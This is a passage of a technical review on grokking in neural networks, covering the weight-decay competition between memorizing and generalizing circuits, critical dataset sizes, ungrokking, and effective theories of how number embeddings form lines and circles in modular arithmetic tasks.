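On training pairs the two tables give identical scores, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Moving a little weight from one circuit to the other changes only the penalty. The penalty for one more unit of weight in circuit i is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa}P_i^2\, w_i^{2/\kappa-1}.$$

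If κ is below 2, the first bit of weight in any circuit costs almost nothing and later additions cost more. The loss is then lowest when both circuits have some weight and the next unit costs the same in each, which gives

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

If κ is above 2, each further unit of output adds less to the weight-decay penalty than the one before, so the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit produces all the output. At κ = 2, the penalty per unit is constant within each circuit, and the more efficient circuit again produces all the output. This case corresponds to the two-feature calculation, in which only one feature survives under weight decay. Varma and colleagues proved both results for any number of circuits that produce the same scores on the training data.

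Their main simulation uses κ = 1.2, P_G = 1, P_M = 2, λ = 0.005, p = 113 and a learning rate of 0.01. The exponent is then 3, and w_G ends eight times as large as w_M. With κ = 1.8 the exponent would be 18 and the ratio about 262,000, which is practically a single winner. Solving the equations for κ = 1.2 gives three stages:

| Stage | w_M | w_G | Training cross-entropy | Penalty | Test cross-entropy |
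|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4.73 | 0 | 4.73 |
| Memorizing circuit settled | 6.7 | near 0 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 6.85 |
| Lowest loss | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

In the middle stage, test performance is worse than guessing because the memorizing table assigns high probability to wrong answers on the test pairs. On the training pairs, the network still assigns a probability of about 0.12 to wrong answers. As in the two-feature example, this error is only enough to offset weight decay for w_M, but it lets w_G grow by about 2 × 0.01 × 0.12, or 0.24 percent, per step. At that rate w_G doubles roughly every 290 steps, but it starts so small that it has little effect for thousands of steps. In the run that Varma and colleagues plotted, w_G became noticeable around step 2,500 and then replaced w_M, while the total norm fell.

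### Three ingredients

Their explanation requires a generalizing circuit that exists alongside a memorizing one, is more efficient than it, and develops more slowly during training. They tested the last two conditions by removing each in turn.

When P_G was raised from 1 to 4, the generalizing circuit became less efficient than the memorizing circuit, and the test loss stayed high throughout. The formula above gives the generalizing circuit one eighth of the memorizing circuit's weight, too little to outweigh the wrong answers. In another run, P_G was 1 again and the generalizing subweight started at 1 instead of 0.005. Both circuits could then grow quickly, and the test loss fell together with the training loss, so there was no grokking.

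These runs show that the three conditions are enough to produce the curves, but not that real networks meet those conditions. Varma and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat the simulation as a quantitative prediction.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, provide evidence on the speed condition from real networks. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. For each size, they measured how many epochs the network took to generalize and how many it took to fit random labels carrying the same amount of information. Random labels follow no rule, so the second number measures memorization alone.

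Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training answers take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters, to store. Some networks well above that size generalized with no delay, so having enough room to memorize is not sufficient for grokking. Larger networks memorized faster. Memorization took about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill, so the time fell from about 3,100 epochs at f = 0.5 to 37 at f = 0.1. Generalization time fell less steeply with size. The smallest networks to show a delay in all ten seeds were near the size at which memorization became faster than generalization.

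The match had a systematic offset, and Song and Ye note that some memorization may also occur while they time generalization. Still, their small networks behave like the simulation with equal speeds. Their fitted curves also predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, and at p = 197 and 199 no size they tried did so in all ten seeds. They compared speeds and not norms, so their results do not test the efficiency condition.

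### The critical dataset size

P_M and P_G are constants in the simulation. Varma and colleagues use a separate argument to show how they should depend on the number of training pairs, D. Suppose a network has fitted D pairs and the experimenter adds one more. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for the new pair, so its weights can stay as they are. A memorizing circuit nearly always gets the new pair wrong and needs extra weight norm to fit it while keeping the others correct. P_M should therefore rise with D while P_G stays flat.

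A lookup table for a handful of pairs should need a smaller weight norm than a set of circles. If P_M starts below P_G and keeps rising with dataset size, the two become equal at some critical size D_crit. Weight decay favors the generalizing circuit above D_crit and memorization below it, where further training should not help. For small p, even the complete table may have fewer than D_crit pairs.

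A simple assumption shows how sharp the change could be. If every stored answer adds the same amount c to the squared norm, then P_M² = cD and D_crit = P_G²/c. For κ below 2, the mixture formula becomes

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

At twice the critical size, the generalizing circuit has 2.8 times the weight of the memorizing one if κ = 1.2, and 512 times if κ = 1.8. The weight decay strength λ does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both circuits' penalties equally. Stronger decay can change how soon the network generalizes, but it should not change D_crit.

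### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues tested the argument on one-layer transformers with p = 113, using largely the same settings as Nanda and colleagues. Their first prediction was about the weight norm each circuit needs to produce scores of a given size. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorize. For networks that only generalize, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) accounted for more than 95 percent of the size of the scores. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed.

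For a given score on the correct answer, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more pairs to store, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. Both results match the prediction, but the spread between seeds was large, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones. The group suspects that different sets of frequencies require different norms, which would make P_G depend on which frequencies the network ends up using.

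The second prediction was that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smaller subsets, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They named this ungrokking. Final test accuracy dropped sharply over a narrow range of subset sizes, with some runs settling near 70 percent at 800 to 1,000 pairs.

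This is their most informative experiment. The networks began with a solution that fitted every pair in the subset, and they were trained on no new examples that could have overwritten it. A theory that attributes poor generalization only to the difficulty of finding the rule doesn't explain why a network would stop using it.

Third, the position of the drop should not depend on the strength of weight decay. The accuracy curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. The group repeated the ungrokking experiment on nine other tasks, including operations on permutations, and in most of them the position again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

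The last prediction was that near D_crit, the network would end with either one circuit or a mixture, and that a mixture would give middling test accuracy after a long delay. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starting weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended in this state, which they named semi-grokking. One reached 83 percent test accuracy. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. A network with 1,532 training pairs rose to about 55 percent accuracy at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, and then reached 100 percent as its weight norm suddenly dropped. They guess that training had found a still more efficient generalizing circuit.

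The theory fits semi-grokking less closely than it fits ungrokking. If κ is literally the number of layers, it is at least 2 in any network with a hidden layer, and the theorem then allows a mixture only when the two costs are exactly equal. The simulation also treats all test pairs alike, so its test accuracy can only be zero or 100 percent once the weights differ. Intermediate accuracy requires the balance between circuits to vary across pairs, and the equations don't include that variation.

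The two experiments also give different thresholds. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to settle near 70 percent, more than twice as many as networks that started from the general rule. Varma and colleagues found that at small dataset sizes, the networks that had first learned the rule always ended with lower training loss. The randomly started networks had therefore not reached the best available solution, and the group concedes that a single D_crit is an oversimplification.

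### Sparse and dense subnetworks

If weight decay moves norm from one circuit to another, the change might be visible in individual neurons. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for this change in a different task, sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, with weight decay of 0.01.

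At intervals during training, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest input weights, until the predictions changed. The smallest set that still reproduced every prediction was the active subnetwork. It was large before the networks generalized, then shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. In five runs it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues also construct networks of six and eight ReLU neurons that compute a product of three signs, and the surviving neurons may implement one of these designs. Four neurons would also be enough, but training did not produce that solution.

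The weight norms of the future survivors were similar to those of other neurons until shortly before the transition. The survivors' norms then grew rapidly while the others slowly decayed. After the transition, the survivors alone reproduced the network's predictions, while the remaining neurons alone reproduced them less and less accurately. These measurements are consistent with a transfer of control between two largely separate groups of neurons, but they are only correlations. Merrill and colleagues consider the norm growth a likely cause of the transition, but they did not test this by holding the norms fixed.

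Their evidence also complicates the label "memorizing". In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer's test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs that were training pairs with a and b swapped. The early network had already learned that order doesn't matter. On division, where order does matter, early test accuracy was near zero. Varma and colleagues measured P_M using networks trained on random labels, which lack this symmetry, so their measurements may overstate P_M for early memorization on addition.

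Sparse parity does not always produce grokking. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks trained on this task generalized no later than they memorized, and their final weights were 1.64 to 1.97 times as large as at memorization by the paper's norm measure. All 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked. The sparse parity result is compatible with the efficiency account, which predicts a delay only when the memorizing circuit is learned quickly and is inefficient. It also means that the competition Merrill and colleagues observed depends on how the network is trained as well as on the task.

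### Thresholds in later experiments

Several groups have since measured how much data a network needs to generalize, with very different results. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained one-layer transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107 and 113. They saw no grokking with 25 percent of the pairs or fewer, and describe 25 percent as the threshold below which generalization is impossible. At 20 percent, the networks did not generalize within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

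Singh and colleagues then trained a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked with a different modulus. The student generalized from 20 percent of the pairs, even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose. They conclude that falling norms and weight decay cannot be the main explanation of grokking.

The distillation result shows that a network can reach the rule without those aids. It is weaker evidence about D_crit, because a teacher's probabilities carry more information than the answers alone and change the loss under which the circuits compete. The 25 percent limit also depends on how long they trained. Varma and colleagues saw full generalization with 12 percent of the pairs, but only after 18 million epochs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20 percent of the pairs for p = 97 as its standard setting for producing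 grokking.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, borrowed a method from physics for distinguishing a true phase transition from a gradual change. They trained two-layer transformers for 40,000 steps with weight decay of 1 and measured how concentrated the hidden layer's variation was in its five largest directions. Across 13 primes, with 50 seeds at each setting, the change from diffuse to concentrated was sharper for larger primes. They also computed a statistic of the spread between seeds, and its curves for different primes crossed at nearly the same training fraction, about 0.39. In a finer scan of six primes from 149 to 397, the crossing was at 0.42.

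If the required fraction of pairs is fixed, the required number grows as p². In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) derives much slower growth for a two-layer network. The derivation defines an energy function that each hidden neuron climbs while it learns independently of the others. With the full table, every peak of this function corresponds to a single frequency. A random sample of about p log p pairs is enough to preserve these peaks with high probability. The required fraction then falls as (log p)/p, so increasing p from 100 to 400 would cut it by about two thirds. In experiments with 2,048 hidden neurons and 20 seeds, the measured boundary between memorization and generalization followed this curve closely.

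The training budgets may explain part of the conflict. Bi and colleagues used batches of 512 pairs and the same number of steps for every prime. At a training fraction of 0.4, their networks went through the training set about 2,300 times for p = 149 but about 325 times for p = 397. If the networks had too little time to generalize on larger tables, the measured boundary would be higher than the one longer training would give. The efficiency argument cannot resolve the conflict because it includes no formula for how P_G and P_M depend on p.

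| Experiment | Modulus | Training length | Share of pairs at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, starting from the learned rule | 113 | to convergence | 6 to 8 percent |
| Varma and colleagues, random start | 113 | millions of epochs | 12 to 16 percent |
| Singh and colleagues | 107 and 113 | up to 30,000 iterations | about 25 percent |
| Bi and colleagues | 149 to 397 | 40,000 steps | about 42 percent |

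The rows are not strictly comparable, because the networks and optimizers differ and Bi and colleagues measured structure in the hidden layer instead of accuracy. But the lowest boundaries come from the runs with the most training or the best start. Most published thresholds probably show how much data a network needs to generalize in a given time, rather than the point at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

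The same distinction matters for weight decay. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. As weight decay increased, the share of seeds that generalized rose from 20 to 90 percent and then fell to zero. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1 for addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, and described generalization below it as suppressed regardless of training time.

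These results appear to contradict the independence that Varma and colleagues found, but the runs were limited in length and did not start from the learned rule. Ootani stopped after at most 1,500 epochs and Kataria after 150,000 steps. Weak weight decay slows the transfer between circuits, so a short run can end before it happens, and very strong decay can eliminate both circuits. Power and colleagues' million-step run without weight decay gives some reason to think longer training could help below Kataria's boundary. Kataria's measurements do support another part of the account, because the weight norm fell between memorization and generalization to a median of 0.42 times its earlier value. Some of that fall may come from the decay of unused starting weights.

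Single runs are poor evidence near any of these boundaries, and Kataria used one seed per setting. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only rounding errors. Of these runs, 49 switched between generalizing and not generalizing, though the overall success rate did not measurably change.

### Measuring efficiency inside a network

The first prediction could be tested cleanly because each network contained, as far as possible, only one circuit. In an ordinary run, both circuits share the same weights, and nobody has a method for dividing the norm between them. Varma and colleagues could divide only the scores, attributing the part made of waves in a + b − c to the generalizing circuit and the rest to the memorizing circuit.

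This division has known errors. On training pairs, both circuits raise the score of the correct answer, so some of the memorizing circuit's output looks like waves and the measure overstates the generalizing circuit's contribution. In semi-grokking runs, the part attributed to the memorizing circuit had large negative scores for correct answers. The measure also ignores the scores of wrong answers, although the loss depends on how far the correct answer's score exceeds them.

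The group used these measures to follow one randomly chosen grokking run. The network fitted its training pairs by step 200. By step 1,500, the generalizing circuit's score on the correct answer had overtaken the memorizing circuit's, but the test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits' scores rose while the total norm fell, so both were apparently becoming more efficient, perhaps because training removed irrelevant weights. The simulation cannot reproduce this because its tables never change and P_G and P_M are fixed.

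Weight norm may also be too narrow a measure for comparing the two circuits. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, rank solutions by the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss surface is around a solution. In a Bayesian analysis, solutions with a lower coefficient receive more probability and have lower expected error on new data. They derive formulas for this coefficient in shallow networks with squared activations, where grokking appears as a move from a solution with a higher coefficient to one with a lower one. The timing of this move still depends on the optimizer.

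Tian interprets ungrokking and semi-grokking differently. On this view, having too few training pairs changes the energy function itself, so that its peaks correspond to memorizing solutions. Near the boundary, peaks of both kinds may coexist, and the learning rate can then affect which kind a neuron reaches. With p = 127 and 20 percent of the pairs, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned frequencies, while a rate of 0.005 led to memorization. In the efficiency argument, the learning rate plays no role at convergence. But Tian's proof that memorization can be the only outcome covers an extreme case, in which all training pairs have the same answer, so it does not establish how small an ordinary random sample must be for this to happen.

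Generalization depends on which pairs are in the training set as well as how many. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) found that leaving whole strips or square blocks of the table out of the training set can limit the test accuracy a network reaches. Networks trained on sets of equal size can therefore generalize to different degrees, but D_crit depends only on size.

Varma and colleagues regard their reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation, since grokking also occurs without it. They suggest that gradient descent has some other bias toward efficient circuits, which would add to the effect of weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks that had grokked lost their generalization after about 10 million steps without weight decay, although the training set had not changed. The suggested bias does not obviously explain this collapse, and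 ungrokking cannot explain it because ungrokking requires a smaller dataset.

The simulation also assumes the speed difference that produces the delay. The starting value of 0.005 makes the generalizing circuit slow, but the equations don't explain why circles take longer to form than a lookup table. Varma and colleagues list this as an open question, along with why the time to generalization rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Answering either question requires equations for how the circles form.

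## How number embeddings organize themselves: the effective theory of 2022

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) proposed equations for how a generalizing solution forms. They started with ordinary addition, without a modulus, where the embeddings of a network that generalizes are evenly spaced along a line instead of around a circle. Their model is an effective theory, a physicist's term for simplified equations that describe a few quantities and ignore the underlying details. This one describes only the positions of the embeddings.

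### Parallelograms

The network gives each number i from 0 to p − 1 a trainable embedding E_i. For the pair (i, j), it adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small multilayer network that produces the answer. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum, so there are p(p + 1)/2 distinct pairs. With p = 10, there are 55 pairs and 19 possible answers.

Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same vector for both pairs and has to give the same answer, 14. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, flattened if they lie on one line. Liu and colleagues consider every case where i + j = m + n and define the representation quality index as the share in which E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n within a small tolerance. The index is 1 for evenly spaced embeddings and almost always 0 for random ones.

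They also used the parallelograms to predict accuracy, counting a test pair as correct if its embeddings had the same sum as those of a training pair with the same answer. For p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings, the predictions closely matched the networks' accuracy. In higher dimensions the index is too strict, because embeddings can be evenly spaced in one dimension and random in the others, and a decoder that ignores the random dimensions will still generalize.

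### The effective loss

Two training pairs with the same answer don't have to have the same sum, because a flexible decoder can map two distant points to one answer. Liu and colleagues assume that training nevertheless pulls such sums together. They describe this pull with a loss that contains no decoder:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ell_0}{Z_0}, \qquad \ell_0 = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P}\left|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\right|^2, \qquad Z_0=\sum_k |E_k|^2.$$

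P is the set of relations that the training set implies, one for every two training pairs with the same answer. The embeddings in these formulas have been shifted and scaled so that their mean is zero and their spread is fixed. Without the division by Z_0, shrinking every embedding to zero would minimize the loss. With it, uniform shrinking changes nothing, and gradient flow keeps Z_0 constant:

$$\frac{dE_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{eff}}}{\partial E_i} = -\frac{1}{Z_0}\frac{\partial \ell_0}{\partial E_i}+\frac{2\ell_0}{Z_0^2}E_i.$$

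The last term multiplies all embeddings by the same factor, so it affects the size of the arrangement but not its shape. Liu and colleagues leave it out when they solve the equation. If R lists one coordinate of all p embeddings, what remains is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -HR, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z_0}\frac{\partial^2 \ell_0}{\partial E_i\,\partial E_j}.$$

As with the tangent kernel, the component along each eigenvector of H shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue (not weight decay, throughout this section). Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line breaks no relation. The third smallest, λ₃, therefore sets the learning time. The slowest distortion shrinks by a factor of e in 1/λ₃ units of time, or 1/(ηλ₃) steps at embedding learning rate η. If λ₃ is also zero, the training set leaves part of the arrangement undetermined, and more training doesn't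 help.

### The numbers 0 to 3

With p = 4, the full table of ten pairs implies only three relations. The pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2) both have the answer 3, so a training set that contains them implies E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2. This relation makes the gap between 0 and 1 equal to the gap between 2 and 3, but it does not constrain the gap between 1 and 2. The positions −1.18, −0.78, 0.78 and 1.18 satisfy it exactly, so if the training set implies no other relation, the effective loss is zero and the embeddings stay where they are.

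Adding the pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) to the training set gives E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, which puts E_1 halfway between E_0 and E_2. All three gaps between consecutive embeddings must now be equal. From the same start, the full flow moves the embeddings to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The remaining relation, E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2, then holds automatically, so a network that has trained on 2 + 2 can also answer 1 + 3.

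Working out the eigenvalues by hand for Z_0 = 4 gives the following times.

| Relations implied by the training set | λ₃ | Learning time 1/λ₃ |
|---|---|---|
| E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2 | 0 | never |
| the same, and E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1 | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| all three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third relation adds no new constraint, but it speeds up learning by about 30 percent. Extra data can therefore shorten the delay even when the existing data already determine the structure.

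Real networks often fall short of this ideal. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on pairs that implied all three relations, some runs satisfied only one of them, or none. Runs with a slow decoder and fast embeddings satisfied more of the relations than runs with a fast decoder and slow embeddings.

### The critical training fraction

For p = 10, the theory predicts that the probability that a random training set fixes the whole line rises sharply when the set contains about 40 percent of the pairs. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to raise the quality index above 0.95 also changed abruptly near 40 percent.

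A rough count explains this number. Ten embeddings have ten degrees of freedom per dimension. Shifting and stretching account for two of these, so the training set must supply eight independent relations. A group of n training pairs with the same answer supplies n − 1 relations. A random 40 percent of the table is 22 pairs, which cover 13.7 different answers on average. They therefore supply about 22 − 13.7 = 8.3 relations, some of which may be redundant.

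Above the threshold, λ₃ rises on average with the size of the training set, so the predicted learning time falls, as it did in the experiments by Power and colleagues. The agreement on timing is only qualitative. In one comparison of trajectories, the embeddings took about 3/(ηλ₃) steps to settle into a line.

This threshold exists because too few pairs leave the rule undetermined, whatever the weight norms, whereas the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues depends on the weight norms of two circuits. The effective theory doesn't explain ungrokking, because an evenly spaced line has zero effective loss for every training set. A network that already has such a line should therefore keep it when the training set shrinks. The two thresholds may also scale differently with p. For ordinary addition, the number of relations needed grows in proportion to p and the table grows as p², so the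 critical fraction should fall as p rises. Tian's estimate for modular addition also falls, while the fraction that Bi and colleagues measured stayed nearly constant.

### Embeddings against the decoder

The structured embedding competes with a memorizing decoder. Either can remove the training error, by bringing sums with the same answer together or by learning to give distant sums the same output. Liu and colleagues varied the speed and weight decay of the decoder and sorted the runs into four phases:

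| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

The group used 45 of the 55 pairs for training, well above the critical fraction, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failures. A fast decoder memorized the training pairs when weight decay was weak and could not even fit them when it was strong. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorization, which led the group to regard it as a result of bad tuning. The best results came when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder. With a far slower decoder, the network still generalized, but late, because the decoder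 took so long to train.

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, reduced this race to two equations. They considered two embeddings that should produce the same output and lie close enough together for the decoder to be approximately linear between them. Let r be half the distance between the embeddings and g the decoder's sensitivity to that distance. With learning rates η_E for the embeddings and η_D for the decoder,

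$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta_E\, g^2 r, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -2\eta_D\, r^2 g.$$

The difference between the two outputs is proportional to gr, so it disappears when either factor reaches zero. If r reaches zero first, the embeddings merge, and whatever the decoder learns about one applies to the other. If g reaches zero first, the embeddings stay apart, but the decoder no longer responds to the distance between them. The quantity g²/(2η_D) − r²/η_E stays constant throughout, so its initial sign determines which factor reaches zero first.

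Suppose both variables start at 1 and η_E = 1. If η_D = 0.1, the quantity is 4, so the embeddings merge and g ends at 0.89. If η_D = 1, the quantity is −0.5, and the embeddings stop at 71 percent of their original distance. For random starting values with equal spread, the probability of merging is (2/π) arctan √(η_E/2η_D). This is 39 percent when the learning rates are equal and 73 percent when η_E is ten times η_D.

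The experiments in *GenEFT* support this formula less well than the paper's text suggests. The formula depends on the ratio of the two learning rates, but Baek and colleagues summarize their results as a limit on the product, which describes a different boundary. They report that the product should stay below about 10⁻⁷. Their networks also had to learn relations among 30 items, such as whether two numbers are equal modulo 3, rather than addition.

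Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, derived a similar theory for any two nearby inputs in a large network. With two fitted effective learning rates, the theory matched the course of training in 20-layer networks of several designs trained on two data points. In their solution, when the starting weights are small, the data determine the final distance between the two representations, and inputs with the same target merge. With large starting weights, the final distance depends on the random start.

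### A decoder that stands still or keeps up

Liu and colleagues justify the effective loss by assuming a linear decoder that hardly changes during training. Such a decoder pulls two sums with the same answer together with a force proportional to the distance between them, which is why the loss contains squared distances. But the delay in grokking, which the derivation is meant to explain, appears when the decoder learns quickly and fits the training pairs while the embeddings are still disordered.

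Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, took the opposite limit, in which the decoder instantly adapts to the current embeddings. With very weak weight decay and enough hidden neurons to fit every training pair, the embeddings E then follow the gradient of

$$\|E\|^2 + \|W^*(E)\|^2,$$

where W*(E) is the smallest set of output weights that fits the training data exactly. In five simulated runs on addition modulo 37, the training error was zero from the start. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100 percent after about 2,000. In this limit the embeddings organize because a better arrangement lets the decoder fit the data with smaller weights. *Omnigrok* gives a reason for the saving: with random embeddings, Liu and colleagues point out, the decoder has to classify on the order of p² separate sums, but with a linear arrangement only on the order of p. For p =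 10 the numbers are 55 and 19.

Measurements in trained networks support the idea that the decoder learns quickly while the layers before it learn slowly but steadily. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied the final linear layer separately from the earlier layers and measured how easily a linear boundary could divide the hidden representations of different answers. On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, between 5 and 50 percent of the total improvement in this measure on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. Until then, the final layer's updates favored the training examples. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) likewise found structure in the embeddings before test accuracy rose, and freezing the embeddings at their random starting values suppressed grokking.

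The evidence is weaker outside arithmetic. The 2022 group also produced delayed generalization on the MNIST digits by using only 1,000 training images and enlarging the starting weights. When Chou and colleagues examined the *Omnigrok* version of this experiment, they found that the hidden representation got worse before test accuracy rose, and they attribute the delay to the unusual training setup. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) objects more broadly that no existing theory, including those based on learned representations, could explain grokking if it occurred in Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models.

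### From lines to circles

The effective loss does not carry over directly to modular addition. If a and b lie on a circle of frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, their sum is

$$2\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The sums of pairs with the same answer lie on the same line through the center but at different distances from it, so the pairs form no parallelograms. Liu and colleagues saw decoders that divided the plane like a pizza, with one slice for each answer, and suggested measuring distance in a way that ignores differences within a slice.

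For the full modular table, every arrangement with mean zero also has the same effective loss, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo p, or adding a constant, leaves the set of relations unchanged. The loss therefore favors no frequency over another, and does not even favor a circle over a random arrangement.

Later models of the embeddings as particles added forces. *Neural Embeddings Evolve as Interacting Particles*, by Mehta, Liu and Tegmark, fitted a force law to the embeddings of networks learning addition. It found an attraction that is quadratic at short range, as in the 2022 theory, and a repulsion that the theory lacks. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, studied addition modulo 17 with two-dimensional embeddings, which formed either grids or circles. Muşat proposed forces that pull sums with the same answer together, align them along a common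 direction, and push sums with different answers apart. A qualitative argument motivated the form of these forces, which Muşat did not derive from the training loss. In 100 simulations at each setting, the number of circles was 0 with an alignment force of 0.5, 17 with a force of 1, and 56 with a force of 2. In the trained networks, stronger weight decay also produced more circles, up to 18 in 100 runs.

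Liu and colleagues observed circles in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 with 256-dimensional embeddings. A plot of the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most showed no structure early in training and a circle once the network generalized. When they projected the random starting embeddings onto the final two directions, part of the final structure was already visible.

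## Equations fitted to the rise and fall of frequencies

In a 2024 workshop paper, Ding and colleagues explored whether one could predict which circles will last from measurements at the start of training, since part of the final circle may already be visible in the random starting embeddings. They treated frequencies as species that compete for limited resources. They measured how a frequency's starting signal affects its chance of survival, then fitted differential equations to the signals during training.

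### From 29 frequencies to a few circles

Ding and colleagues' network gives each number from 0 to 58 an embedding of 128 values. It joins the embeddings of a and b end to end and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each to produce 59 scores. They trained it on 80 percent of the pairs for 30,000 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01. They chose a large weight decay, 0.5, so that the network would generalize quickly.

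With p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, and each has a signal ‖F_k‖² that measures its size in the embeddings. The starting embeddings are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each of the 128 coordinates contributes 59 to a signal on average. A signal therefore starts near 59 × 128 = 7,552, with a standard deviation of about 9 percent. The largest of the 29 is typically almost 20 percent above the average.

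After training, three to five signals usually remained large and the others had fallen almost to zero. The 59 numbers formed a clear circle in the plane of each frequency with a large signal, but had collapsed toward the center in the planes of the others.

A handful of circles is roughly what the network needs to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered m frequencies chosen at random, each contributing a cosine of the same size to the scores. They estimated how large m must be for the right answer to beat every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ:

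$$m > \frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For δ = 0.156 and ρ = 1/2, this reduces to m > ln p, or m > 4.1 when p = 59. Raising ρ to 0.9 raises the bound to 5.7, so it agrees only approximately with three to five circles. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, with moduli from 7 to 4,013 for transformers.

The formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies but doesn't explain why training stops near it. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs often keep every frequency, as the network of He and colleagues did. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduces the number to a few, but they don't know why. One possible explanation, which their experiments did not test, is the size-dependent growth in the three-layer linear equations, because both changes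 add a layer of weights.

### Embedding size, hidden width and weight decay

Ding and colleagues compare the embedding dimension d to the resources of an ecosystem. Raising d from 16 to 128 increased the average number of surviving circles, and so did raising p at a fixed d.

They also froze the random embeddings and trained only the later layers. The test loss was much lower when d exceeded p. A projection that turns the random embeddings into a clean wave has d adjustable numbers and must satisfy p equations, one for each embedded number. Once d is at least p, the projection exists for every frequency. At the default size, the first hidden layer can therefore get perfect circles of all 29 frequencies from untrained embeddings if it learns the right projections.

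When McCracken and colleagues widened the hidden layer from 128 to about 8,000 neurons, their networks tended to learn fewer frequencies, so the comparison with resources does not extend to the rest of the network.

Without weight decay, all the frequencies in Ding and colleagues' networks survived and the networks failed to generalize. As weight decay increased, the number of circles gradually fell. The two-feature equations match the first result but not the falling count, since features of equal efficiency can coexist in them even with decay.

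### Which frequencies survive

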